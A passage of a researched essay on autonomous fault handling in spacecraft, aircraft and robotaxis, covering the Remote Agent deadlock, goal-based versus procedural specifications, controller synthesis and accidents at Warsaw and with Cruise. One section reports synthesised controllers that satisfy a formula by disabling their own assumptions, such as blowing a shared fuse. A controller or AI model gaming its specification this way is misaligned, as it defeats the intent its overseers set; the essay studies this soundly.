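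The ground team used the Executive's manual commands to gather information, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met. They found the error by late afternoon and quickly wrote a patch. The project's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. The team instead designed a six-hour version of the experiment, tested it overnight, and ran it on the Friday with the error still in place. This shorter version met the remaining objectives.

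Friday's run also had a real fault. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so the agent's record of the engine no longer matched the engine's actual state. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues write that resending readings at regular intervals would have prevented it, but they had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

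The Remote Agent handled all four simulated faults but neither of the real ones. Livingstone's model covered switches, valves, sensors and other hardware, but not the inner workings of the Executive. In its press release, JPL credited the Remote Agent with providing all the clues needed to solve the deadlock, but people noticed the problem, asked for the information and found the error.

As a safeguard, either the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection software or the ground team could shut down the Remote Agent with a single command. But an engine that fires for too long is not broken, and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The ground team noticed the problem because they knew what was supposed to happen next.

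### What model checking found

Two years before the flight, another group at NASA had found an error of the same kind in a different part of the Executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they found it with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker explores every order in which the parallel parts of a program can run and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, while ordinary testing tries only the orders that happen to come up.

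If some condition on the spacecraft stops holding, the software must stop every task that depends on it. In April and May 1997, researchers used the model checker SPIN to check the part of the Executive that enforced such rules. SPIN needed a simplified version of the program, so they reduced about 3,000 lines of code to 500 by hand, which took about 12 person-weeks. Each check then took no more than 20 seconds. They found five errors, which the developers said testing would probably have missed. In one, if a change arrived after the software had checked for changes but before it began waiting for them, the software would never respond to it.

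The flight error followed the same pattern, but in code that the programmers wrote after this study ended. Nobody had asked the group to check the new code. Their job was to evaluate the method, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight.

After the deadlock, the group tried to find its cause over a weekend without talking to the people who already knew it. They knew only that it involved communication between the Planner and the Executive. On Friday, some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a small model of those lines and ran it through a model checker. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock that had occurred in space.

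This is good evidence that model checking can find faults that testing misses. The deadlock had not appeared in over 300 hours of full-system tests on the ground. It is weaker evidence that a model checker could have searched the whole Remote Agent, because people had to choose which lines to model, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The method also proves things only about the model, so the check will pass if the person who simplifies the code leaves out the detail that causes the fault.

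### Flying with part of a wing missing

An aircraft that loses part of a wing can't go into safe mode and may not have time for a careful diagnosis. Some flight control systems therefore skip fault isolation and identification. They use adaptive control instead, measuring how far the aircraft's response differs from the intended one and adjusting the control law until the difference shrinks.

In April 2008, the American defence research agency DARPA and its contractor Rockwell Collins tested this approach on an unmanned, reduced-scale F/A-18 jet. *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft* (Gavrilets, 2008) reports that the aircraft jettisoned part of its right wing, losing 41% of the wing's area moment on one flight and 60% on the next. Area moment weights each piece of wing by its distance from the body, so the outer 37% of a rectangular wing makes up 60% of its area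 moment. DARPA (2008) announced the loss of "the majority of the right wing", which probably overstates the area that came off.

One layer of software regained control within about a second by changing the angle at which the whole aircraft flew, so that its body helped produce the forces that the wing no longer could. Another layer adjusted the strength of the controller's responses over about a minute, which cut the typical roll error from 4.1° to 2.4°. The aircraft then landed by itself, with a sideways error that fell below a metre on the final approach. The aircraft depended on the faster layer to stay under control. When the engineers briefly switched that layer off, the aircraft rolled to 90° and lost height until they switched it back on.

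Two flights are too few to show how often such a recovery would succeed. In the company's simulations with varied wind and turbulence, every aircraft survived 20% damage, but only 90% survived 30% damage. In 2010, FlightGlobal reported that the model had landed safely after losing 80% of its right wing, which is evidence of recovery from greater damage, but from only one flight.

NASA had more mixed results with a piloted aircraft, a modified F-15 fighter. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which software froze one of the two movable tail surfaces. When the pilot then pulled the nose up, the aircraft pitched half as strongly as it should have and also rolled. A neural network adjusted the control law to compensate. In one test it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and the pilot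 said the aircraft felt much like a healthy one.

With the network on, however, the other pilot had a side-to-side oscillation in two of three tests. He rated the aircraft's sideways handling 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without the network, he had given the same failures overall ratings of 3 and 4 for precise flying. The engineers found that a larger adjustment in one part of the network would have prevented the oscillation. They had programmed the network to ignore small errors so that it wouldn't keep adapting to noise. The errors in the oscillation were small enough that the network ignored them too, which is another example of the threshold problem.

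### Learning to diagnose and recover

Researchers now often train software to do parts of this work instead of programming each part by hand. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) surveys controllers that learn by trial and error to keep a spacecraft pointing the right way after a fault. In one, FaultNet, a neural network estimates how much strength an actuator has lost, and a second learned program uses the estimate to compensate. Others adapt without a separate diagnosis, much as the damaged F/A-18 did.

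A learned controller may still rely on something else to identify the fault, which is the hard part. For example, the aircraft controller in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* is given which control surface is stuck and its position.

The accuracy of learned fault diagnosis can depend heavily on operating conditions. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) compares nine methods on tasks that include detecting a damaged ball in a bearing. Under one operating condition, every method was at least 99.8% accurate. Under another, the top-ranked method was 88% accurate and three of the others were only about 53% accurate. Those three also had calibration errors, the gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy, of about 45 percentage points. A controller that acted on such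 a diagnosis could shut down the wrong part.

Language models can draw on written manuals and procedures as well as sensor data. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026), an unmanned submarine runs on conventional software until a detector finds something abnormal. The software then sends a language model the vehicle's state, recent sensor readings and available recovery actions, and the model returns a diagnosis and a plan. The software checks the plan's format before carrying it out, which catches plans the vehicle can't read but not readable plans that are wrong. The submarine exists only in simulation so far.

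*SatMend* (2026) uses language models on the ground to prepare software repairs for satellites that are in contact only some of the time. The Remote Agent's developers also had to repair a spacecraft's software from the ground. They had a patch within about a day but did not send it because nobody had time to test it. Writing patches faster will help in such cases only if testing speeds up as well.

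*Space AI* (2025) argues that operators should adopt machine-learned recovery software only with verification, a safe fallback and clear limits on what it may do. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) also calls for explanations, and pairs a neural fault detector with information about which part of the satellite is probably responsible, so that operators can check the detector's alarms.

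### Faults outside the model

Detection handles unforeseen faults better than the other steps do. A residual can grow whatever the cause, as long as the fault affects something the system measures and predicts. Isolation and identification have more difficulty because they usually choose from a list of known faults.

Suppose a diagnosis program knows two faults, a stuck valve and a dead sensor, and considers them equally likely beforehand. It then gets readings that would occur in 1 in 500 cases of a stuck valve and 1 in 100,000 cases of a dead sensor. The probability of a stuck valve comes out as

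0.002 / (0.002 + 0.00001) ≈ 99.5%

The program gives a stuck valve a probability of 99.5%, even though a stuck valve hardly ever produces such readings. The figure means only that a stuck valve explains the readings much better than a sensor fault does.

The designer can add "something else" to the list with a prior probability of, say, 1%. But the program also needs an estimate of how often an unknown fault would produce these readings. The probability of "something else" is 83% if the estimate is one time in two, but 50% if it is one time in ten. Nobody can measure this frequency without knowing what the unknown faults are.

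Researchers call the general problem open-set diagnosis. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines it as training a program on known faults, then testing it on both known and unknown ones. The program must identify the known faults and reject the unknown ones. Rejecting an unknown fault prevents a confident misdiagnosis but does not repair the fault. Stengel doubted that any system could learn about a new kind of failure and respond to it properly at the same time, except by chance.

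The damaged F/A-18 is a partial exception. Its software didn't need a list of the ways a wing can break, because every kind of damage caused an error in the aircraft's motion, and the remaining control surfaces could reduce that error. Adaptive control doesn't help when a fault causes no such error or is in the controller itself.

The Remote Agent's model also left out some hardware faults on purpose. Its designers gave the main power lines no failure state because they considered such a failure too unlikely, and too deadly, to be worth diagnosing. That was a reasonable decision, but they could not make a similar one about the deadlock because they had not anticipated it.

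## How does saying what a system should achieve differ from saying how?

The ground team noticed the Remote Agent's deadlock because they knew the engine should have stopped. Software can compare the actual result with the intended one only if someone has given it the intended result as well as the steps, and traditional spacecraft instructions contain only the steps.

### A broken heater

Suppose a spacecraft's camera takes sharp pictures only between −10 and 0 °C, and engineers want pictures from 14:00 to 14:20. They could send a procedural specification, which lists the steps, such as "switch heater 1 on at 13:30 for 20 minutes". Or they could send a goal specification, which gives only the result, such as "keep the camera between −10 and 0 °C from 14:00 to 14:20".

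The camera starts at −30 °C. Either of its two heaters warms it by 1.5 °C a minute, and once warm it cools by about 0.3 °C a minute with the heaters off. If heater 1 works, the procedure does its job. The camera reaches 0 °C at 13:50, then cools to −3 °C by 14:00 and −9 °C by 14:20. If heater 1 is broken, the two instructions lead to different results:

| Time | With the procedure | With the goal |
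|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | The computer switches on heater 1 | The software picks heater 1 and switches it on |
| 13:35 | No action | The camera should be at −22.5 °C but is still at −30 °C, so the software concludes that heater 1 has failed |
| 13:36 | No action | The software switches on heater 2 |
| 13:50 | The computer switches off heater 1 | The camera reaches −9 °C |
| 14:00 | The camera takes blurred pictures at −30 °C | The camera takes sharp pictures |

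The computer following the procedure reports no failure because it issued every command on time. The temperature sensor reads −30 °C throughout, but the procedure doesn't connect that reading to the heater. The engineers discover the problem when the pictures reach Earth.

The software given the goal can compare the reading with the intended result, but it has to do so in time to start heater 2 by about 13:46, because that heater takes just over 13 minutes to bring the camera to −10 °C.

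An engineer could also protect the procedure by adding "if the camera is below −25 °C at 13:40, switch on heater 2". This works only if the engineer foresees the fault, and it doesn't stop a camera that is already warm enough at 13:30 from overheating, whereas the goal covers both cases.

Stating the goal doesn't provide a way to fix the failure, however. Somebody had to install a second heater and give the software a model in which heater 2 warms the camera. Without that heater and model, the software could detect the failure but not correct it.

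### What the goal omits

The procedure limits how much energy the heater can use. If the heater draws 10 watts, 20 minutes of heating takes 3.3 watt-hours from the battery. The goal has no such limit. If the camera's insulation tears and the heater has to run from 13:30 to 14:20, it uses 8.3 watt-hours, which might leave too little for the radio. The goal also leaves out whether heater 2 warms a nearby instrument that must stay cold.

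*Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System*, by Barrett, Knight and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works through a similar problem. A spacecraft's heater draws 10 watts and its transmitter draws 25, which leaves 5 watts in reserve. The designers want at least 4. A backup heater that drew 12 watts would keep the transmitter just as warm but cut the reserve to 3.

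The designers can also make the reserve a goal, but software enforces only the limits that someone thought to include. Detecting a breach is also easier than fixing it. If the reserve fell too low, the software could not directly trace the shortage to the goals that caused it, so the easiest safe response was to drop every request and enter safe mode.

People who carry out instructions fill in what the instructions leave out. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2007), in *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures*, looked at how astronauts and ground controllers use NASA's tens of thousands of written procedures, few of which state their purpose. If a procedure tells an astronaut to verify that a temperature is 100 degrees and it isn't, the astronaut understands that somebody should make it 100. A human pilot can follow the instruction to land where it is "not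 too bumpy", but an automatic pilot needs a definition of bumpy and a sensor to measure it.

Kortenkamp and colleagues designed a procedure language that makes some of this explicit. A "verify" instruction compares a reading with a target and stops the procedure if they differ. An "ensure" instruction makes the same comparison but responds to a difference by issuing a command to bring the reading to the target. Procedure writers can also attach conditions that must hold before, during or after a step.

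### From robot arms to spacecraft

By the 1970s, roboticists wanted to give robots instructions as goals. Factory workers usually programmed a robot arm by moving it through a task and recording its joint positions. Programmers could instead write code that used sensors, but this took expertise that few factory workers had. *Robot Programming* (Lozano-Pérez, 1982) reviewed a third approach, task-level programming, in which the user describes what should happen to the objects and a planner works out the robot's movements.

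The user would write INSERT PEG IN HOLE. The planner would turn this into a program that moves the peg above the hole, tilts it slightly so that the tip is more likely to drop in, searches in a spiral if it misses, then straightens the peg and pushes. The planner needs the shape and mass of every object, the friction between peg and hole, the limits of the robot's joints, and an estimate of how far off each object's position might be. Lozano-Pérez warned that building this model could take far more effort than writing the robot's program by hand.

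He also found that a description of the finished assembly can contain too much or too little information. A model of a round peg in a round hole includes the peg's rotation, which doesn't matter, while a model of a nut on a shaft leaves out how tight the nut needs to be. Designers of task-level languages therefore let users specify some of the "how" by naming operations as well as results, as in "screw in the nut to this torque".

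At JPL, engineers applied the idea to whole spacecraft in the Mission Data System, a software design they developed from about 2000. JPL's *MDS Architecture* defines a goal as a constraint on the system's knowledge of a state over an interval of time. For the camera, this would be

−10 ≤ T̂(t) ≤ 0 for every t from 14:00 to 14:20

where T̂ is the system's estimate of the temperature. A command takes effect at one moment, but a goal applies throughout its interval, so the software can check continually whether it is succeeding.

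Because the constraint applies to the temperature estimate, a sensor stuck at −5 °C would make the goal appear satisfied while the camera froze. JPL's engineers tried to address this by also allowing goals about the quality of the estimate. For example, an operator could require the system to know the temperature to within 1 °C, which might force it to consult a second sensor.

Barrett and colleagues describe how the software fills in the steps. An operator asks for ten minutes of transmission, starting 6,000 seconds from a reference time. The transmitter works only when warm, so the software adds a goal to keep it between 10 and 20 °C, another to warm it up beforehand, and another to have the heater on throughout. If the heater switches itself off at 5,400 seconds, the software moves the start of the warm-up and turns the heater on again. If the heater switches off at 5,910 seconds instead,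 only 90 seconds remain, which is too few for the warm-up because it takes at least 100.

The design includes six general responses to a failed goal. Unless the designers specify something else, the software starts with the third and works down the list:

1. Delay the failed goal.
2. Delay the larger goal that it serves.
3. Find another way to achieve the failed goal.
4. Find another way to achieve the larger goal.
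5. Drop the operator's request.
6. Drop all requests and enter safe mode.

After a failure at 5,910 seconds, rescheduling can't help. If the designers have supplied an emergency method that transmits slowly without a warm transmitter, the software can use it and still start on time. The operator gets the ten minutes of transmission but less data. If the operator cared about the amount of data, the goal should have specified it.

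### Why operators wanted goals, and why managers refused to fly them

Nobody can know in advance how much time or energy a Mars rover will need for a drive, because nobody knows how loose the ground is until the wheels are on it. Barrett and colleagues note that because the rovers that landed in 2004 used fixed commands, their operators had to study one day's results and write the next day's commands while the rover was inactive. A Martian day lasts about 24.6 hours, so the operators' shifts started later each day.

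Fixed commands also reach the spacecraft without their purpose, as Daniel Dvorak complained in a 2008 comparison listed in JPL's *Publications*. Planners on the ground know what each command is for and which limits protect the spacecraft, but they send only the commands. When conditions differ from the forecast, the spacecraft can do little but enter safe mode and wait. In a 2001 paper, Robert Rasmussen wanted spacecraft whose "actions are derived by reasoning, not by edict". According to Tech Briefs, his team treated faults as normal conditions that could arise at any time, whereas earlier designers had assumed that faults would rarely interrupt a sequence.

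*Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations* (GSAW, 2006), the slides from a working group Dvorak chaired, adds that a spacecraft given goals can take advantage of opportunities as well as survive problems, and that people can read goals more easily than command sequences.

Freed, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, written around 2005, that mission managers usually judged such software too risky to fly. The managers had sensible reasons. The software makes decisions that are hard to inspect, and it was usually either a research product, written partly to generate publications, or a custom program on its first mission. NASA let one onboard planner run the Earth Observing-1 satellite, but only after the satellite had finished its main mission.

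*Goal-based Operations* (Ingham, 2006) summed up the managers' attitude as "If it hasn't flown before, I don't want to fly it". New software could never build a flight record under that rule. *A Customer View of Goal-Based Operations for Human Space Exploration* (Hart, Mishkin and colleagues, 2007) also listed feasibility, reliability and user acceptance among the remaining challenges.

The Mission Data System met this resistance. JPL planned to use it on the Mars Science Laboratory rover, later named Curiosity, but the rover landed in 2012 with more conventional software adapted from earlier missions.

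Developers had more success where a mistake would do less harm. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, goal-driven software ran an experimental water recycling system with about 200 sensors and actuators. According to Freed and colleagues, it ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours. Engineers at first insisted on keeping a person there overnight, but stopped after three months. On Orbital Express, a 2007 mission to test satellite servicing, planners on the ground converted written procedures into models that a computer could use for planning. *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness in Operations Planning* (Knight, Chouinard and colleagues, 2014) reports fewer planning errors, a smaller daily staff and no misconfigured commands. Both results favour planning by goals, but in both cases people could reach the planning computer.

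### What has to be true for an instruction to work

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave an account of instructions that helps to explain this disagreement. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), they separated three things. The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world. The specification, S, describes what the machine should do, using only things it can sense or control. Domain knowledge, K, consists of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Engineers have to show that

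S, K ⊢ R

which means that S and K together logically imply R.

R requires the camera's real temperature to stay between −10 and 0 °C from 14:00 to 14:20. The machine has no direct access to this temperature, so S might be "from 13:30 to 14:20, run a heater when the sensor reads below −8 °C and stop when it reads above −2 °C". K then has to include the facts that the heater warms the camera and that the sensor's reading matches the camera's temperature.

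Each item in K is an environment assumption, a statement about the world that must be true for the specification to give the wanted result. The procedure and the goal depend on different ones:

| Assumption | Needed for the procedure? | Needed for the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Heater 1 works | Yes | No, if heater 2 does |
| The camera starts near −30 °C | Yes | No |
| Engineers predicted the heating and cooling accurately | Yes | Only roughly |
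| The temperature sensor is accurate | No | Yes |
| The software chooses and switches heaters correctly | No | Yes |

Replacing a procedure with a goal swaps assumptions about the heater and the camera for assumptions about the sensor and the software. Whether this is a good swap depends on which assumptions are more likely to be false. Freed and colleagues note that timed commands work well on a probe's long cruise between planets, because most of what will happen can be predicted from celestial mechanics. The ground on Mars is much harder to predict, so the case for goals is stronger there. The managers who refused to fly goal-based software doubted the last row of the table.

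The software's model of the spacecraft can also be wrong. Freed and colleagues report that such models are hard to write because the engineers who know the hardware are usually not the programmers who know the notation. For the Remote Agent, programmers wrote the models with help from the spacecraft's engineers and had to revise them many times.

### Computing a controller from a goal

In some cases, a computer can work out from a goal what the controller should do and prove that it will succeed. The user writes a formula of the form "if the environment assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In a process called synthesis, an algorithm then searches for a controller that makes the formula true whatever the environment does.

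A simplified version of the camera problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let w₁ mean that heater 1 works and w₂ that heater 2 works. The formula is

□(w₁ ∨ w₂) → □(−10 ≤ T ≤ 0)

where □ means "always", ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then". It requires the camera to stay in range as long as at least one heater works at every moment.

We divide the range into a low band, from −10 to −5 °C, and a high band, from −5 to 0 °C. In each time step, running one working heater moves the camera up a band, and running none moves it down a band. At the start of each step, the controller receives the camera's current band and whether each heater works. The two bands and four heater combinations (both work, only heater 1 works, only heater 2 works, or neither works) give eight states.

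The algorithm repeatedly deletes states from which the controller can't be sure of keeping the camera in range. Without the assumption that a heater always works, it proceeds as follows:

1. In the low band with no working heater, the camera gets too cold. Delete this state.
2. In the high band, heating makes the camera too hot. Not heating moves it to the low band, where both heaters may turn out to be broken. Delete all four high-band states.
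3. In the other three low-band states, heating moves the camera to the high band, which the algorithm has already deleted, and not heating makes it too cold. Delete these too.

No states are left, so no controller can guarantee the result. With the assumption, only six states are possible, and the algorithm deletes none of them. The controller it produces runs one working heater in the low band and none in the high band. Nobody had to write that rule, and it comes with a proof that it satisfies the formula. But the proof covers nothing else, and the formula still counts as satisfied if both heaters break and the camera freezes.

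Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) that the worst-case time for synthesis from general formulas in this logic grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

Engineers can avoid the worst of this by restricting the formulas they write. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2006), Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar gave an algorithm for a useful class of formulas whose time grows with the cube of the number of states. But 20 yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and each extra variable doubles the number of states and multiplies the bound by eight. Practical tools often do much better than the bound by processing large sets of states together, but a spacecraft has many more than 20 variables. One of Barrett and colleagues'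 simplest tests, in which a rover had to wait, turn, drive three metres and park, used a model with 54 interacting state variables, many of which could take more than two values. Instead of this kind of synthesis, the Mission Data System used a planner that looked for one workable schedule and searched again if something went wrong.

### Is there a real line between "what" and "how"?

An instruction can be a goal from one point of view and a procedure from another. "Keep the camera between −10 and 0 °C" is a goal for the software that controls the heaters. For a geologist who wants to know what a moon is made of, the same instruction is a detail of how to take pictures, which are only one way to find out. In the Mission Data System, even "heater on" is a goal, because it constrains the heater's state over a time interval and the software checks that the constraint holds.

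The difference is also a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which a procedure turns into a goal. Freed and colleagues describe a series of small steps from timed commands towards full autonomy. Operators might first let the software adjust the timing of actions, then change their order, then choose between methods, and finally decide which goals to pursue.

When William Swartout and Robert Balzer wrote *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), the standard advice was to finish specifying what a system must do before deciding how to build it. They argued that this is impossible in practice, because physical limits and imperfect foresight force engineers to change the specification as they build.

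Their example was a machine that sorts packages. Packages slide down a branching chute, and switches steer each one to the right bin. An obvious specification is that every package reaches its bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and if two get too close together, a switch may not have time to move before the second arrives. The designers then have to decide what should happen to a misrouted package, a question that arises only because they chose chutes and switches.

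The water recycling system at Johnson Space Center needed a similar revision. Its software sensibly shut down part of the system whenever the pressure fell too low. Freed and colleagues report that midway through the test, engineers had to start clearing some of the tubes by hand, which often lowered the pressure enough to trigger the shutdown. The programmers added a way for staff to suspend the shutdown for 20 minutes. They could not have written this exception at the start because nobody knew the tubes would need clearing.

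Swartout and Balzer's argument refutes the idea that people can write a complete goal once and leave the machine to achieve it. The distinction is still useful because, at any given level, it matters whether the system has the intended result in a form it can check and whether it may choose how to achieve that result. If goals need revision as people learn how the system behaves, someone has to keep watching closely enough to see when a revision is due.

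### What procedures offer in return

Engineers can predict what a machine with a fixed procedure will try to do. They can simulate its one sequence of commands, add up the energy it uses, and check that no two commands conflict. If the software can choose between two methods at ten points, it could follow 1,024 sequences, and more if timing also varies. Freed and colleagues warn that this makes traditional testing less effective, and that each freedom operators grant makes behaviour less predictable.

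Dvorak's working group claimed the opposite, that goals make the checking of plans "more rigorous and complete". Both claims can be right because they concern different checks. A goal makes it easier to check whether a plan or an outcome matches what people intended, while a procedure makes it easier to check beforehand what the machine will do. Checking beforehand what the machine will do matters more if nobody can intervene once it has started.

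JPL engineers have since tried to recover some of this predictability. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes a process for a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Scientists state their goals and rank them, since the spacecraft may not have time for all of them. The team then simulates the range of things the onboard software might do and, if some outcomes look bad, changes the goals and simulates again before sending anything. Afterwards, other staff have to work out what the spacecraft decided and why, which is harder than confirming that it followed a list of commands. JPL's operators tried mock-ups of the tools and found them suitable, but nobody has yet tested the process with a spacecraft at Neptune.

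### An AI-planned drive on Mars

Engineers can also have software on Earth turn a goal into a procedure, then check the procedure before a machine carries it out. JPL did this with the Perseverance rover on 8 and 10 December 2025, when the rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. It covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

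Human planners normally study the terrain and choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, JPL's engineers gave the job to Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out a path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

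The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. JPL describes the route as the work of AI "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic reports that the rover's drivers made minor changes. Ground-level images, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

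| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Where to place the waypoints | Claude, with minor changes by engineers |
| How to write the route as commands | Claude |
| Whether the route was safe enough to send | Engineers, with the help of a simulation |
| How to steer around obstacles between waypoints | The rover's own navigation software |

JPL let the model choose the route but kept the power to approve it. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so the engineers had to find any mistake before they sent the commands. They could examine the whole route, as they would a human planner's, because the model produced a fixed list of waypoints. They estimate that the model will halve planning time. Two successful drives are too few to show how often such a route would contain a serious mistake, or how often a reviewer would miss it.

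## How can a system meet its specification and still cause harm?

The engineers who reviewed Perseverance's route could compare it with the goal they had set, but that cannot reveal an error in the goal itself, or in an assumption that the goal, the plan and the simulation all share. Norbert Wiener warned about machines that achieve the wrong purpose, and investigators have since documented several ways this happens. In the accidents described here, the controller did what its designers had specified, and people still died or suffered serious injuries.

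### Landing on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Although the aircraft was in working order, it ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft's software determined whether it was on the ground. Two of the devices that slow an A320 after landing are dangerous in flight. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Airbus therefore programmed the A320 to keep both locked until it had landed. In 1991, after the A320 had entered service, a thrust reverser opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223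 people on board.

No sensor directly measures whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the software used other measurements. It unlocked the spoilers if a load of at least 6,300 kg compressed the shock absorber on each main landing gear, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. It unlocked the reversers only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

At Warsaw the pilots came in fast because earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings were still holding up much of the aircraft's weight. The left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The tyres were probably skimming over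 water, and the wheel brakes, which depended on a separate measure of wheel speed, took about four more seconds to start working.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification held, but the domain knowledge was false:

| | At Warsaw | True during the nine seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, S | The software unlocks the spoilers and reversers when the sensor conditions hold, and only then | Yes |
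| Domain knowledge, K | An aircraft on the runway meets the sensor conditions | No |
| Requirement, R | The spoilers and reversers work when the aircraft is on the runway | No |

A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft later decelerated at about 2.1 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed about 1,820 metres to stop from the 87.5 m/s at which it first touched down, and 2,030 metres of runway remained. The margin is too small to prove that earlier braking would have saved the aircraft.

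The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the locked devices as a limit on the crew's options. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The crew's decisions and the software's design can both explain the accident, because those decisions led to an unusual landing in which the software's assumption about ordinary landings did not hold.

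The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the lock. An override would remove the assumption about shock absorbers but add an assumption that no pilot would ever use it by mistake in the air.

### Proofs with a false premise

A controller synthesised automatically from a formula comes with a proof that it satisfies the formula, but the formula may not cover every situation that matters. For example, one camera's formula required the controller to maintain the right temperature only if at least one of its two heaters worked at every moment. If both failed, even for a single step, the controller could leave a heater off permanently after it recovered and still satisfy the formula.

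A controller can also make its own assumption false. Suppose that running both heaters at once blows a fuse they share. A controller that switches on both heaters in the first step disables them, which satisfies the formula permanently even though the camera freezes. The synthesis algorithm may return this controller because it satisfies the formula, just as one that keeps the camera warm does.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck reported in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) that synthesis tools often produce strategies of this kind. Their algorithm rules out any controller that prevents the environment from meeting certain assumptions. This excludes a controller whose strategy is to blow the fuse, but a heater can still break by itself. Designers who anticipate that failure can add a second requirement, such as bringing the camera back into range soon after a heater recovers.

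### Pulling over with a person underneath

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, programmed its cars to respond to a collision by either staying stopped or pulling over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), they would pull over "in many cases". Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise also had a commercial reason to clear the road, because its stranded cars had blocked streets in San Francisco and drawn heavy criticism.

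On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and adding to her severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. The firm's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes a chain of errors:

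1. After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.
2. At the moment of impact, the car's own body hid most of her from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Only a raised leg was visible, pointing towards the next lane.
3. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
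4. It ranked collisions by the likely severity of injury, and this side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane, not an emergency stop.
5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software moved the car to find a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the incident. Unlike the A320, the car had a safe response available, but the software chose another because it misjudged the collision. The car stopped when it did only because one of its wheels slipped against the pedestrian and the software treated the slip as a malfunction.

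Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. A camera on its left side had her legs in view the whole time. Koopman uses the crash to criticise the term "minimal risk condition", because stopping at the edge of the road is less risky than stopping in traffic only if the car can get there safely.

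Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that its update would have kept the car still in this crash.

### One sensor and a quick pilot

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high, MCAS moved the tail's horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS.

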